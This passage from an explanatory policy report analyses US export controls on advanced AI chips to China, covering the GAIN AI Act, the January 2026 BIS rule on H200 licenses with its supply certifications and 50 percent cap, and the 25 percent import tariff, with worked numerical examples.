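| Sales that need a license | To all countries except those in three groups made up mostly of US partners | To buyers in countries of concern or with a parent there | Same as the House bill |
| Sales that need certification | To countries under a US arms embargo or hosting their military or intelligence facilities | All sales that need a license | All sales that need a license |
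| Public notice | Includes price and quantity | BIS decides the contents | BIS decides, but cannot require publication of customers, terms, delivery dates or prices |
| Time for Americans to respond | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
| Terms for the American buyer | Those in the notice | Those on which the seller offers the chips | Not specified |
| Deadline for BIS guidance | 90 days | 120 days | 90 days |
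| Exemption for trusted US companies | No | Yes | Yes |

The September amendment also called for an online portal where Americans could see planned sales and combine small requests to match a large order. The separate bills left such procedures to BIS. Both barred officials from choosing among competing American buyers, so a seller could still favor its largest customers.

### One order through the certification

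Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H20s to a cloud company in Hangzhou under the Senate bill. The sale needs a license because of the H20's memory bandwidth. Nvidia publishes a notice and waits three weeks. On the last day, a startup in Ohio asks for 2,000 of the chips. The startup then has three more weeks to take material steps, which might mean signing a contract or paying a deposit. If it does, Nvidia must give it preference for the 2,000 chips and can continue with the other 8,000.

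Nvidia next checks its American orders. A company in Texas ordered 3,000 H200s in January for delivery in July. If six months is the standard lead time, the order does not count as a backlog, even though the company is still waiting. Nvidia forecasts no harm to American supply over the next year, confirms that the Hangzhou company is not getting a better price and signs the certification. BIS then reviews the sale on security grounds and can still refuse it.

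The Texas company could wait a long time without preventing the export. In a shortage, standard lead times may grow from six months to nine, and an order that takes nine months would then be on schedule. A customer that Nvidia's sales staff had persuaded to delay ordering would not count unless it had sent a formal request. A startup that can't rent enough computing power from a cloud company might have no order with Nvidia that could count as a backlog.

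The right of first refusal would also have done little for an American company that wanted a different chip from the one being exported. An H20 is a poor substitute for a B200, which has about 15 times its TPP. The bill's reference to comparable chips might have helped, but Nvidia could have argued that chips so different in performance are not comparable. BIS would have had to decide how similar the chips' manufacturing had to be for them to count as comparable.

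A strict reading, by contrast, could have blocked large sales, because the bill required "no current backlog" without an exception for small numbers. One overdue American order for a few comparable chips could have stopped the sale of thousands of H20s that no American buyer wanted. BIS's guidance on comparable chips and standard lead times would have largely determined whether the certification was a formality or close to a ban.

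### How it would have joined the existing controls

The certification was required for a license but did not entitle the seller to one. It would therefore have mattered only for chips that officials were willing to license, such as the H20, and for stronger chips if the government later relaxed the ban.

The September amendment combined a ban with a priority rule. Its statement of policy called for BIS to deny licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to restrict weaker chips as long as Americans were waiting for them. The separate bills omitted this statement. Under those bills, a president could have allowed H200 sales to China once the seller had certified that American customers came first.

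The Act would also have been harder to set aside than the Diffusion Rule, because it would have been a statute rather than a regulation. The two separate bills would have settled whether a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia needed a license for H100s, which BIS left unclear until May 2026.

The separate bills relaxed some controls for American cloud companies. A "trusted United States person" could send chips without certain licenses to its own data centers in any country that was not a country of concern. To qualify, a company had to meet security standards, undergo annual audits or provide attestations, and keep at least half of its covered computing power in the United States. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company.

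The House version of this exemption cited section 742.6 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contains the main license requirement for covered chips. The Senate version cited section 742.4, which contains other national security controls. Read literally, the Senate exemption would have left the main requirement in place, probably because of a drafting error.

Neither bill restricted renting out computing power, so a cloud company with no Chinese parent, trusted or not, could still rent it to Chinese developers without first offering the chips to Americans.

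### Do chips for China come out of American supply?

The case for the Act depended on whether sales to China left American buyers with fewer chips. In a March 2025 paper, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Gregory Allen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had argued that they did. He wrote that since 2022, Nvidia had been limited by how many chips TSMC could make, and customers outside China were ready to buy all of them. Any chips sold to China would therefore have left fewer for customers elsewhere, most of them American. As evidence of the shortage, he cited a dinner at which Larry Ellison of Oracle and Elon Musk, by Ellison's account, begged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for more chips.

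Huang seemed to confirm the shortage on an earnings call in late August 2025, when he described "the buzz" that H100s and H200s were sold out, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia soon corrected that impression. In a statement reproduced by TipRanks, the company said that cloud companies were renting out every H100 and H200 they had online, but that Nvidia could fill every new order for those chips without delay. It added that "selling H20 has no impact on our ability to supply other NVIDIA products."

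A cloud company may be able to rent out every chip it owns but lack the electricity or buildings to install more, so high demand for rented chips does not prove that Nvidia has no new ones to sell. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo made a similar distinction and suggested that waits of several months might be normal for advanced chips.

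Later sales figures support Nvidia's claim about its older chips. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later. In late 2025, Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s but unfilled orders for 3.6 million Blackwells, the newer generation that includes the B200. American customers were mainly waiting for Blackwells, so what matters is whether making H20s delayed those chips.

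Selling China the H20s that Nvidia already had in stock probably would not have left American buyers short of chips. Nvidia could not turn those H20s back into factory capacity, and American buyers could get stronger chips. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that Nvidia had 600,000 to 900,000 H20s in July 2025, as Yang and Li reported in *Nvidia scrambles back to TSMC as China H20 demand outstrips supply*.

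Nvidia had ordered 300,000 new H20s from TSMC, and its claim that these had no effect on its other products is hard to accept. TSMC said in the third quarter of 2025 that its advanced packaging capacity, which new H20s needed, was sold out into 2026. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the Act, told Transformer that Nvidia's distinction between chips for the US and Chinese markets made little sense because the same factories made both. Nvidia could ask TSMC for more Blackwells instead of H20s.

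The best estimate of the size of the effect comes from IFP's analysis of the H200 in 2026, after the government had agreed to allow its sale to China. IFP concluded that making a chip for China displaces American supply when the chip shares a manufacturing input with chips for Americans, the input is scarce, and Americans would otherwise have received the chips made with it. It found strong evidence that new H200s met all three conditions, but only weak evidence that selling existing H200s would displace American purchases at current prices.

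Memory shows how the trade-off works. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while a B200 uses eight of the same type. If memory suppliers cannot increase production at all, the memory for 100,000 H200s could instead have gone into 75,000 B200s:

100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000

With a TPP of about 36,000 per B200 and 15,832 per H200, the lost computing power is about 1.7 times what China gains:

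(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,832) ≈ 1.7

This is an upper limit because IFP assumed that supply was completely fixed and that memory was the constraint on production. It does not apply directly to the H20s of 2025, when supply was less tight.

In March 2026, while Nvidia waited for China to approve H200 imports, it moved TSMC capacity from that chip to its next generation, Vera Rubin, which American companies had ordered. The move shows that Nvidia could switch capacity between chips for China and chips for Americans, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) cites it as evidence of a direct trade-off.

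Power shortages complicate Allen's claim about the whole period since 2022. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quoted Microsoft's chief financial officer, who said in October that the company had been short of space or power for the past few years, and not really of chips. CNAS, a think tank that favors restricting exports to China, agreed that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but found that chip production became the tightest constraint in 2026. The Act's sponsors therefore had a stronger factual case a few months after Congress rejected it than when they proposed it.

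Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an American company would have bought a chip at the price Nvidia offered in China. The right of first refusal would have provided some of this missing evidence, because Nvidia would have had to offer the chip to American buyers first. If those buyers could learn the Chinese price, their responses would have shown whether they would pay it.

### Objections to the Act

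Brookings also argued that a right of first refusal would push down prices. A Chinese company might offer less if it could negotiate a deal and then lose the chips to an American buyer. Foreign chipmakers could also use the public notices against their American rivals. The Senate bill reduced this risk by letting sellers keep prices and customers secret, though they still had to reveal that chips were for sale. The argument about prices conflicts with the claim that Americans already had enough chips. If they did, few would use their right, and Chinese buyers would rarely lose a deal.

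Brookings's criticism of the definition of backlog was stronger. Regulators might disagree with a careful seller about what counted as a standard lead time, or judge its forecast in hindsight. Trouble at a supplier's factory could also delay American orders. The seller had to forecast only what it could reasonably foresee, but an existing backlog blocked certification even if the seller had not caused it.

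Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, raised a more basic objection in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. He considered the Act protectionist because it favored American chip buyers even when an export posed no security threat. He also described the weaker chips as otherwise unrestricted, which was out of date because the H20 had needed a license since April. The Act's supporters were open about its economic purpose. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the Senate's vote a win for both economic competitiveness and national security. People who think national security depends on having more AI computing power than China will see less difference between those two aims.

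Howell also warned that paperwork could delay deliveries to American customers. Domestic sales needed no license, so delays would mainly have affected Chinese orders. His concern fits the September amendment better, because that version required licenses for sales to many third countries.

Critics compared the Act to the Diffusion Rule, and Huang said it would be even worse for the United States. Like that rule, the September amendment required licenses for much of the world. The later bills dropped this requirement, and no version contained national quotas. The later bills did keep a condition similar to one in the rule, requiring trusted companies to keep at least half of their computing power at home.

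Opponents also feared that American companies would lose the Chinese market. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, shared Lutnick's aim of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips, and he thought this mattered more than limiting sales. The Act would have allowed exports of chips that American buyers did not want. If American buyers did want them, Nvidia would still have earned the revenue at home, but Chinese customers might have turned to Huawei.

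### Lobbying and the defense bill

Microsoft, Amazon and Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the Act. The two companies would have gained priority over Chinese buyers and could have applied for the exemption for trusted companies. That exemption may help explain why Microsoft supported the Act despite saying that its main shortage was electricity. Brookings criticized the Act even though it receives funding from both companies.

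Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Act, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). The conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity also opposed it, warning of red tape in *GAIN or Lose act*. None of the leading AI developers had taken a formal public position when Transformer reported on the dispute in the autumn. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the developers feared that Nvidia would move them to the back of the line. If he was right, the companies with the best evidence of a shortage had a reason not to discuss it publicly.

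On October 9, the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass its defense bill, which included the GAIN AI Act. The vote was on the whole bill, and senators had put the Act in a package of noncontroversial amendments, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), so the count is weak evidence of support for the Act itself.

The House had passed a defense bill without the Act, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it. The White House lobbied against it. *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership* (Fedasiuk, 2025) called the White House's opposition one of the administration's more baffling reversals. On December 3, Huang came to Washington to meet President Trump and leading lawmakers. He called the decision to leave the Act out "wise," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress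 rejects chip export bill*.

The negotiators left the Act out of the final text, which they released on December 8. The House approved the text on December 10 by 312 votes to 112, and the Senate on December 17, again by 77 to 20 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Trump signed it the next day. A month later, BIS adopted the principle of protecting American supply in its rule on the H200, and Banks introduced another chip bill in 2026.

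## January 2026: the H200 rule and its tests of American supply

On December 8, 2025, the day negotiators released a defense bill without the GAIN AI Act, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to export the H200 to China under a presumption of denial.

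The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into a rule, effective January 15. Officials now judge applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips to China case by case, provided the seller certifies that it meets conditions on security and American supply. The US-supply test requires that exports to China not reduce or delay the supply of chips to American customers. Weeks earlier, the White House had lobbied against a similar test in the GAIN AI Act.

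### Why the administration chose the H200

Nvidia had first sought permission to sell China a slimmed-down Blackwell chip, but officials including Secretary of State Marco Rubio blocked it, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China*. David Sacks and Howard Lutnick backed the H200 as a compromise that they believed would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without putting China ahead of the United States in AI.

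ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, supported both halves of that argument in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). China's government wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips even if those chips lagged, so the American ban was furthering its goal. The H200 also belonged to a chip family that Nvidia had introduced in 2022 and since replaced. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

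The argument about Huawei depends on whether H200s would replace Chinese chips or add to them. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimated, with a wide margin of error, that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. Chinese companies had already ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions*. With demand that far above domestic output, Huawei could probably sell everything it made in 2026 even if Nvidia competed, so H200s would mostly add to China's computing power. Sacks's claim is easier to defend over a longer period, because developers who write their software for Nvidia chips may be slower to switch once Huawei can make more.

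### Which chips and which buyers qualify

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the standard working memory in computers and includes HBM. BIS counts the bandwidth of all the DRAM attached to a chip, inside or outside the package, so a designer cannot get under the limit by moving memory out of the package.

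The table uses the manufacturers' published ratings.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,919 | 5,300 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The TPP limit is only 0.4 percent above the MI325X's score, so BIS evidently based it on that chip, much as it had based the 2022 thresholds on the A100. But a chip just below the 2026 limit still needs a license, which BIS can refuse, whereas a chip just below the 2022 thresholds needed none.

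The new policy covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for the other countries in Group D:5, Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, reexports to China from third countries, and transfers within China. Alibaba can therefore seek H200s for a data center in Hangzhou, but an application for the same chips for its data center in Malaysia still faces that presumption.

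This reverses the logic of the headquarters test, which BIS introduced to stop Chinese companies from getting chips abroad that they could not get at home. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire saw an advantage in preventing Chinese cloud companies from using these chips to compete with American companies in other countries. The drawback he saw was that every chip BIS licenses goes to China itself, where developers can use it for training and other sensitive work and American officials are least able to check on it.

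Because reexports do not qualify, a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States before it goes to China. The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* that the seller then owes a 25 percent import tariff.

### Commercial availability in the United States

The seller must submit its certifications with the license application or commit to submitting them before export. If it does neither, BIS applies the presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

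BIS's summary of the rule limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) took this to exclude chips designed solely for export, as the H20 was. But the regulation itself does not include this condition and only requires the seller to report how many units it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. The seller must also give the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed, memory capacity and peak power use, and explain any changes to these figures since launch.

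A company could therefore argue that a chip launched in June 2026, for example, is eligible. This would gain it little if the chip were made only for China, because the volume cap limits exports to half of American sales, and a chip with no American sales could not be exported at all. Under the policy, the cap and the availability condition together remove most of the incentive to design a weaker chip for China alone, as Nvidia did with the H20.

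### Enough supply and no delay to American orders

The seller must certify, with supporting data, that the United States has enough of the product. It must also certify that it will not fill the Chinese order if doing so would cause "any delay" to an American order, allowing for normal lead times.

The protected orders include those for any of the seller's "advanced-node integrated circuits," not just the chip going to China. This category is defined by how a chip is made, and covers logic chips from roughly the 16-nanometer generation onward and some memory. If Nvidia sells H200s to China, a late delivery of B200s in Texas or of gaming cards to an American retailer can count against the sale.

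The certification also covers new orders, so the seller's duty probably continues after BIS grants the license. Suppose Nvidia obtains a license in March for 20,000 H200s and an American company orders Blackwells in April. If making the remaining H200s would delay the Blackwells past their normal delivery date, Nvidia has certified that it will not ship the H200s.

This protection applies only to customers in the United States who will use the chips there, so an American cloud company equipping a data center in Malaysia is not protected. It also covers only the applicant's own products. Because BIS has not defined normal lead times, the protection weakens when a shortage lengthens waits, as the GAIN AI Act's protection would have.

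The test is easiest to pass for H200s that Nvidia has already made, because few American companies were still buying them. IFP counted only 23,000 H100s and H200s sold worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. The evidence from prices is mixed. Chinese companies had reportedly agreed to pay about $27,000 per H200, while online sellers in the United States asked $30,000 to $34,000. Some large buyers could apparently get the chip for less than $20,000.

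IFP would find a diversion if even one American customer was willing to buy an H200 at the Chinese price but could not get one. That standard goes further than the wording of the rule, which protects orders from being delayed by exports. The wording does not cover a startup that never orders an H200 because it finds the chip too expensive.

### No diversion of foundry capacity

The seller must also certify that making the chips for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or more advanced chips for American end users. A foundry, such as TSMC, manufactures chips that other companies design.

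This certification covers the whole industry. If Nvidia books more capacity at TSMC for H200s and Google receives fewer of its own AI processors as a result, Nvidia has diverted capacity, even if its own American customers received everything on time. The allowance for normal lead times is part of the certification about orders, so a seller can't easily rely on it here.

Newly made H200s raise a difficulty that chips already in stock do not, because making them uses production capacity. According to IFP, Nvidia produced about 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026, when TSMC's advanced production lines were fully booked. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwells on closely related processes, which share 85 to 90 percent of their tools with the newer process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. TSMC is also converting older lines to the newer process, and steady orders for H200s could slow the conversion.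 IFP concluded that BIS should examine whether making the 250,000 chips diverted production capacity.

Nvidia can switch its reserved production capacity between chips. So if it argued that its Chinese orders used only capacity it had already reserved, it would still have to show that those production slots could not have gone to a chip for American users.

The wording fits memory makers less neatly because they don't usually make chips to customers' designs, so a seller could argue that a shortage of HBM has nothing to do with foundry capacity. But John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called the DRAM shortage an "immediate challenge" under the rule, according to Bloomberg's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). He has a good argument even on a narrow reading of "foundry," because Nvidia fails the certification about orders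 if it puts scarce memory into H200s and its American Blackwell orders run late.

A larger difficulty is that the seller must certify something it may not know. Nvidia can see its own orders and contracts but not what TSMC would have made for Google or Apple with the same equipment. BIS reserved the right to check certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate," which would allow it to question TSMC and the memory makers. It did not publish a method for deciding when diversion has occurred. IFP proposed a list of questions on utilization, order backlogs and prices.

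### The 50 percent cap

BIS also limited export volume. The seller must show that the aggregate TPP of a chip exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of that of the same chip shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The American total runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the country to the date of the license application.

BIS's introduction to the rule describes the cap in terms of shipments, and Morgan Lewis thought sellers could measure it either in units or in performance. For a single model, the two methods give the same answer. Every H200 has the same TPP, which appears on both sides and cancels out:

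chips exported to China × 15,832 ≤ 0.5 × chips shipped for US use × 15,832

The methods would differ only if sellers could add several models together, and the regulation does not allow that. It identifies a product by the five specifications in the application. The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP but different memory, so each has its own allowance.

Suppose Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s for use in the United States by the day it applies:

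- aggregate TPP of the US shipments: 1,000,000 × 15,832 = 15.83 billion
- half of that, the limit for China: 7.92 billion
- the limit in chips: 7.92 billion ÷ 15,832 = 500,000 H200s

If Nvidia has already exported 200,000 H200s to China, it can export another 300,000. At that limit, China would receive half as many chips as Americans do. But those 500,000 H200s would total 7.92 billion TPP, about ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Switzerland over three years through individual licenses.

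BIS did not explain how to treat licensed chips that have not yet shipped. Because the regulation counts exports, several pending applications could each appear to fit within the same unused allowance unless officials add them up.

### What happens when American buyers move on

The table continues the example with invented annual sales. It compares the BIS cap, which uses a cumulative count that never falls, with an alternative that counts only the current year's American sales.

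| Year | H200s shipped for US use that year | US total since launch | BIS cap on total exports to China | Yearly allowance under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 2025 | 500,000 | 900,000 | 450,000 | 250,000 |
| 2026 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| 2027 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0 |

As American buyers switch to Blackwells, the allowance stops growing, but any unused part remains available for exports to China. Nvidia could ship all 500,000 chips there in 2027, when no American customer is buying H200s. Under the annual alternative, it would no longer be able to ship any by then.

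The cap therefore lets China buy a large number of older chips but prevents it from becoming their main long-term customer. It does not reliably reflect whether Americans are short of chips at the time of a sale. If a shortage of Blackwells pushed American companies back to the H200, every two they bought would raise the cap on exports to China by one. Only the certifications about orders and foundry capacity could then limit exports.

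Estimates of the real cap vary because Nvidia does not publish American sales by model. IFP estimated 787,500 H200s for China, assuming that about three quarters of all H200s had gone to the United States. CNAS estimated 850,000, or the equivalent of about 890,000 with the MI325X included, assuming that 85 percent of 2 million H200s had gone to the United States. McGuire's figure of about 1 million is based on an estimate that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s to American customers.

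Saif Khan, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the rule would allow about 2 million chips like the H200, which he compared to the computing power of a typical leading American AI company, according to Deccan Chronicle. The number is plausible if BIS also licenses H100s, since McGuire thought another million of those might qualify. CNAS estimated the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s for all eligible chips. But the 25 percent tariff covered only the H200 and MI325X, and CNAS took this to mean the government would license only those two. By May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 of them, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, which is close to the CNAS estimate of the cap.

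*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the AI policy think tank IAPS, projected that the allowance would grow by 150,000 chips a quarter at first and then level off. That figure is probably much too high because it is based on Nvidia's 2024 production. At the sales rate of late 2025, the allowance would have grown by fewer than 12,000 chips a quarter even if every H100 and H200 sold had gone to an American customer.

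### Independent testing in the United States

Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform no better than the application states. The laboratory can test a sample it chooses. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and earn nothing from the sale beyond its fee. No company from a D:5 country or Macau may control it. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and sellers that use it lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

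Testing would reveal whether a shipment labeled as H200s contained B200s or chips that the manufacturer had altered, but not who will use the chips or whether American customers had to wait for them. Nvidia also publishes the H200's specifications, so tests of an ordinary shipment would mostly confirm known figures. The testing requirement also brings the chips to the United States, which lets the government collect its 25 percent share as a tariff, according to Mint's *Trump administration enacts security rules for Nvidia's China chip sales*.

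### Customer screening and remote users

The remaining certifications concern who will use the chips. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes and that nobody on the Entity List is a party to the sale. Barred users must not get remote access. The seller must also describe the physical security at the buyer's site and obtain the buyer's Know Your Customer procedures for checking its own customers.

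If the buyer plans to rent out computing power, the seller must give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. Such a buyer must agree not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any user not listed in the application, unless BIS consents. It must also not give barred parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.

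Morgan Lewis called this a significant departure from BIS's long-standing position that remote access to cloud computing is not in itself an export, but BIS did not withdraw that position. It put conditions on renting into a license that the seller needs anyway for the physical chips, much as it had done in the Diffusion Rule.

A cloud company in Hangzhou that bought H200s had to disclose its Chinese users in advance, while one in Singapore with no Chinese parent could rent H200s to the same users without telling BIS. Disclosure is also awkward for a large cloud company whose customers change daily. The regulation requires a list of intended users but sets no schedule for updating it.

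### Comparison with the right of first refusal

The GAIN AI Act and the January rule were both meant to put American customers ahead of Chinese ones, but different problems would have come to light under each. The Act would have required the seller to announce the sale and let American buyers come forward, whereas under the rule the seller itself certifies the sale's effects, and American customers may never hear of it.

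The table compares the Senate bill of November 2025 with the rule.

| Situation | GAIN AI Act | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| An American startup wants the chips but has not ordered any | The startup can respond to the notice and take the chips | No protection until it places an order |
| An American order for the same chip is late for reasons unrelated to China | The backlog blocks the license | The sale can go ahead if it does not add to the delay |
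| Making H200s delays American orders for B200s | Blocks the license if BIS considers the chips comparable or the seller could foresee the harm | The seller must not fill the Chinese order |
| The Chinese buyer gets a better price than Americans | The seller cannot certify the sale | No rule on price |
| A very large sale delays no American order | No limit on quantity | China can receive at most half the American total |

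The Ohio startup from the earlier example would have gained nothing from the January rule. A large cloud company waiting for Blackwells would probably prefer the rule, because it would not have to persuade BIS that a Blackwell is comparable to an H200.

The Act's test of existing backlogs was harsher but simpler. Officials would have had to establish that an overdue order existed, which contracts and delivery records could show. Under the rule, they have to establish that the Chinese sale caused or would cause the delay. That requires a judgment about what Nvidia and its suppliers would have done without the sale.

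The rule also doesn't require the public notices proposed in the Act, and responses to those would have given BIS evidence of American demand. Officials instead have to rely on data from the seller, the company with the most to gain from a license. Neither the rule nor the Act protects customers in allied countries, because chips they would have bought can go to China without delaying any American order. CNAS pointed out that this is in tension with the administration's program to promote exports of American AI to allies.

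### Can the government enforce the conditions?

McGuire's main criticism was that applying the rule faithfully would block most or all exports, while applying it loosely would leave the original security concerns unaddressed. He doubted that any seller could credibly promise to leave American supply unaffected when HBM was so scarce. He also thought Commerce would find it difficult, if not impossible, to prove that a certification was knowingly false.

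His second point is stronger after BIS has issued a license than before. The government would have to show what Nvidia knew to punish it for a false certification. But because the seller must supply the evidence, BIS can refuse a license simply because it finds the supporting data unconvincing. It could deny every application for newly made H200s on the ground that the seller had not shown how the capacity would otherwise have been used.

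Some conditions are also easier to check than others. BIS can compare shipping records with the cap, and a laboratory can measure a chip. Delays to Nvidia's customers appear in its order records, and IAPS noted that those customers have a reason to complain. It expected foundries to be less forthcoming, since they have no incentive to report how they allocate capacity.

Once the chips are in China, the American government depends largely on the buyer to comply. IAPS argued that BIS would have almost no leverage, because it cannot switch off an H200 remotely and a company that has received hundreds of thousands of chips may not fear losing later shipments. CNAS added that Chinese law requires companies to assist the armed forces and security services, so a cloud company might have to serve users it had promised to exclude. Screening customers by name would also miss many of these users. CNAS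 cited research finding that nearly three quarters of the organizations winning multiple AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

The likely buyers included Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, though the listing does not by itself bar a sale under the EAR. In October 2026, a university on the US export blacklist with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Either the chips were licensed and got past the screening, or they reached China by another route.

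The administration says the conditions are demanding. Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" them (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). In November a BIS spokesperson described them to WFTV as significant additional security requirements. But officials may not have applied them strictly. Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

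The Chinese buyers also commented on the detailed license conditions. Early in 2026 Commerce sent its proposals to Nvidia, which collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance and relayed their views to US officials. Khaleej Times reported this from a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. Commerce replied that agencies routinely discuss conditions with applicants and that the final conditions protected national security. It is not known whether officials accepted any of the edits.

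BIS can loosen the rule without seeking public comment, because export control rules are exempt from that usual requirement. CNAS noted that the administration could raise the limits or approve exports above the cap at any time. McGuire worried most that the rule would be extended to newer chips. He calculated that applying the same 50 percent formula to Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 in 2027 could allow 2.5 million of them to go to China.

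## January to October 2026: the 25% tariff, the licenses granted and the chips delivered

On January 14, 2026, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow class of imported AI chips that includes the H200. The tariff took effect the next day, as did the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on the H200. BIS reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States, so a seller has to import chips made in Taiwan before sending them to China, and it owes the tariff when they enter the United States.

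By May 11, BIS had licensed almost 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. Nvidia's revenue suggests that the company had sold only a small fraction of that number by late October, largely because the Chinese government let few chips in.

### How the tariff works

The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff applies to chips in two narrow performance ranges, and to computers and parts that contain them. The H200 falls in one range and AMD's MI325X in the other.

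Importers owe no tariff on chips for most American uses, including large data centers, research, repairs, startups, consumer products and the public sector. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, therefore describes the tariff as one on chips not intended for use in the United States. That description is nearly right, but the proclamation exempts a data center only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. An established company equipping a 40-megawatt site in Ohio would owe the tariff on its H200s unless another exemption applied.

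Companies that import goods and then export them can normally reclaim most of the duty through a refund called drawback. The proclamation rules out drawback for these chips, so companies cannot recover the tariff on H200s they send to China.

The 25 percent tariff applies wherever the chip goes next, so an H200 that enters Texas on its way to France is taxed at the same rate as one bound for China. But Nvidia can avoid the tariff on the French order by shipping it directly from Taiwan, whereas a direct shipment to China would face a presumption of denial.

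The two measures are an odd combination as policy. Trump found that importing these chips threatens national security unless it helps build up the American technology supply chain. Yet Nvidia brings the chips for China into the country only because BIS will not review their export case by case unless it does.

### One H200 on its way to Hangzhou

Suppose a cloud company in Hangzhou has agreed to pay $27,000 for an H200, about the price in reported Chinese deals. TSMC makes the processor, and Nvidia has the finished module shipped to the United States. Customs charges the tariff on the declared value. If that equals the selling price, the duty is:

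$27,000 × 25% = $6,750

After paying the $6,750 tariff, Nvidia has $20,250 left for its costs and profit. An independent laboratory tests a sample from the shipment, and Nvidia exports the chip under its BIS license. The Chinese government must then let the chip into the mainland. If it refuses, Nvidia cannot reclaim the tariff through drawback.

*US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford) describes the government's share as 25 percent of revenue, but a tariff is a percentage of the goods' value at the border, which can be lower than the final price. If customs accepted a value of $20,000, for instance because that was the price in an earlier sale between companies in the supply chain, the duty would be $5,000, or 18.5 percent of what the Hangzhou company pays.

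The duty also depends on whether the chips arrive in a server, because the tariff applies to the server's full value. Nvidia would owe $75,000 on a server with eight H200s and a declared value of $300,000. It would owe $54,000 on eight separate H200s at $27,000 each, so it would save $21,000 by assembling the server after import.

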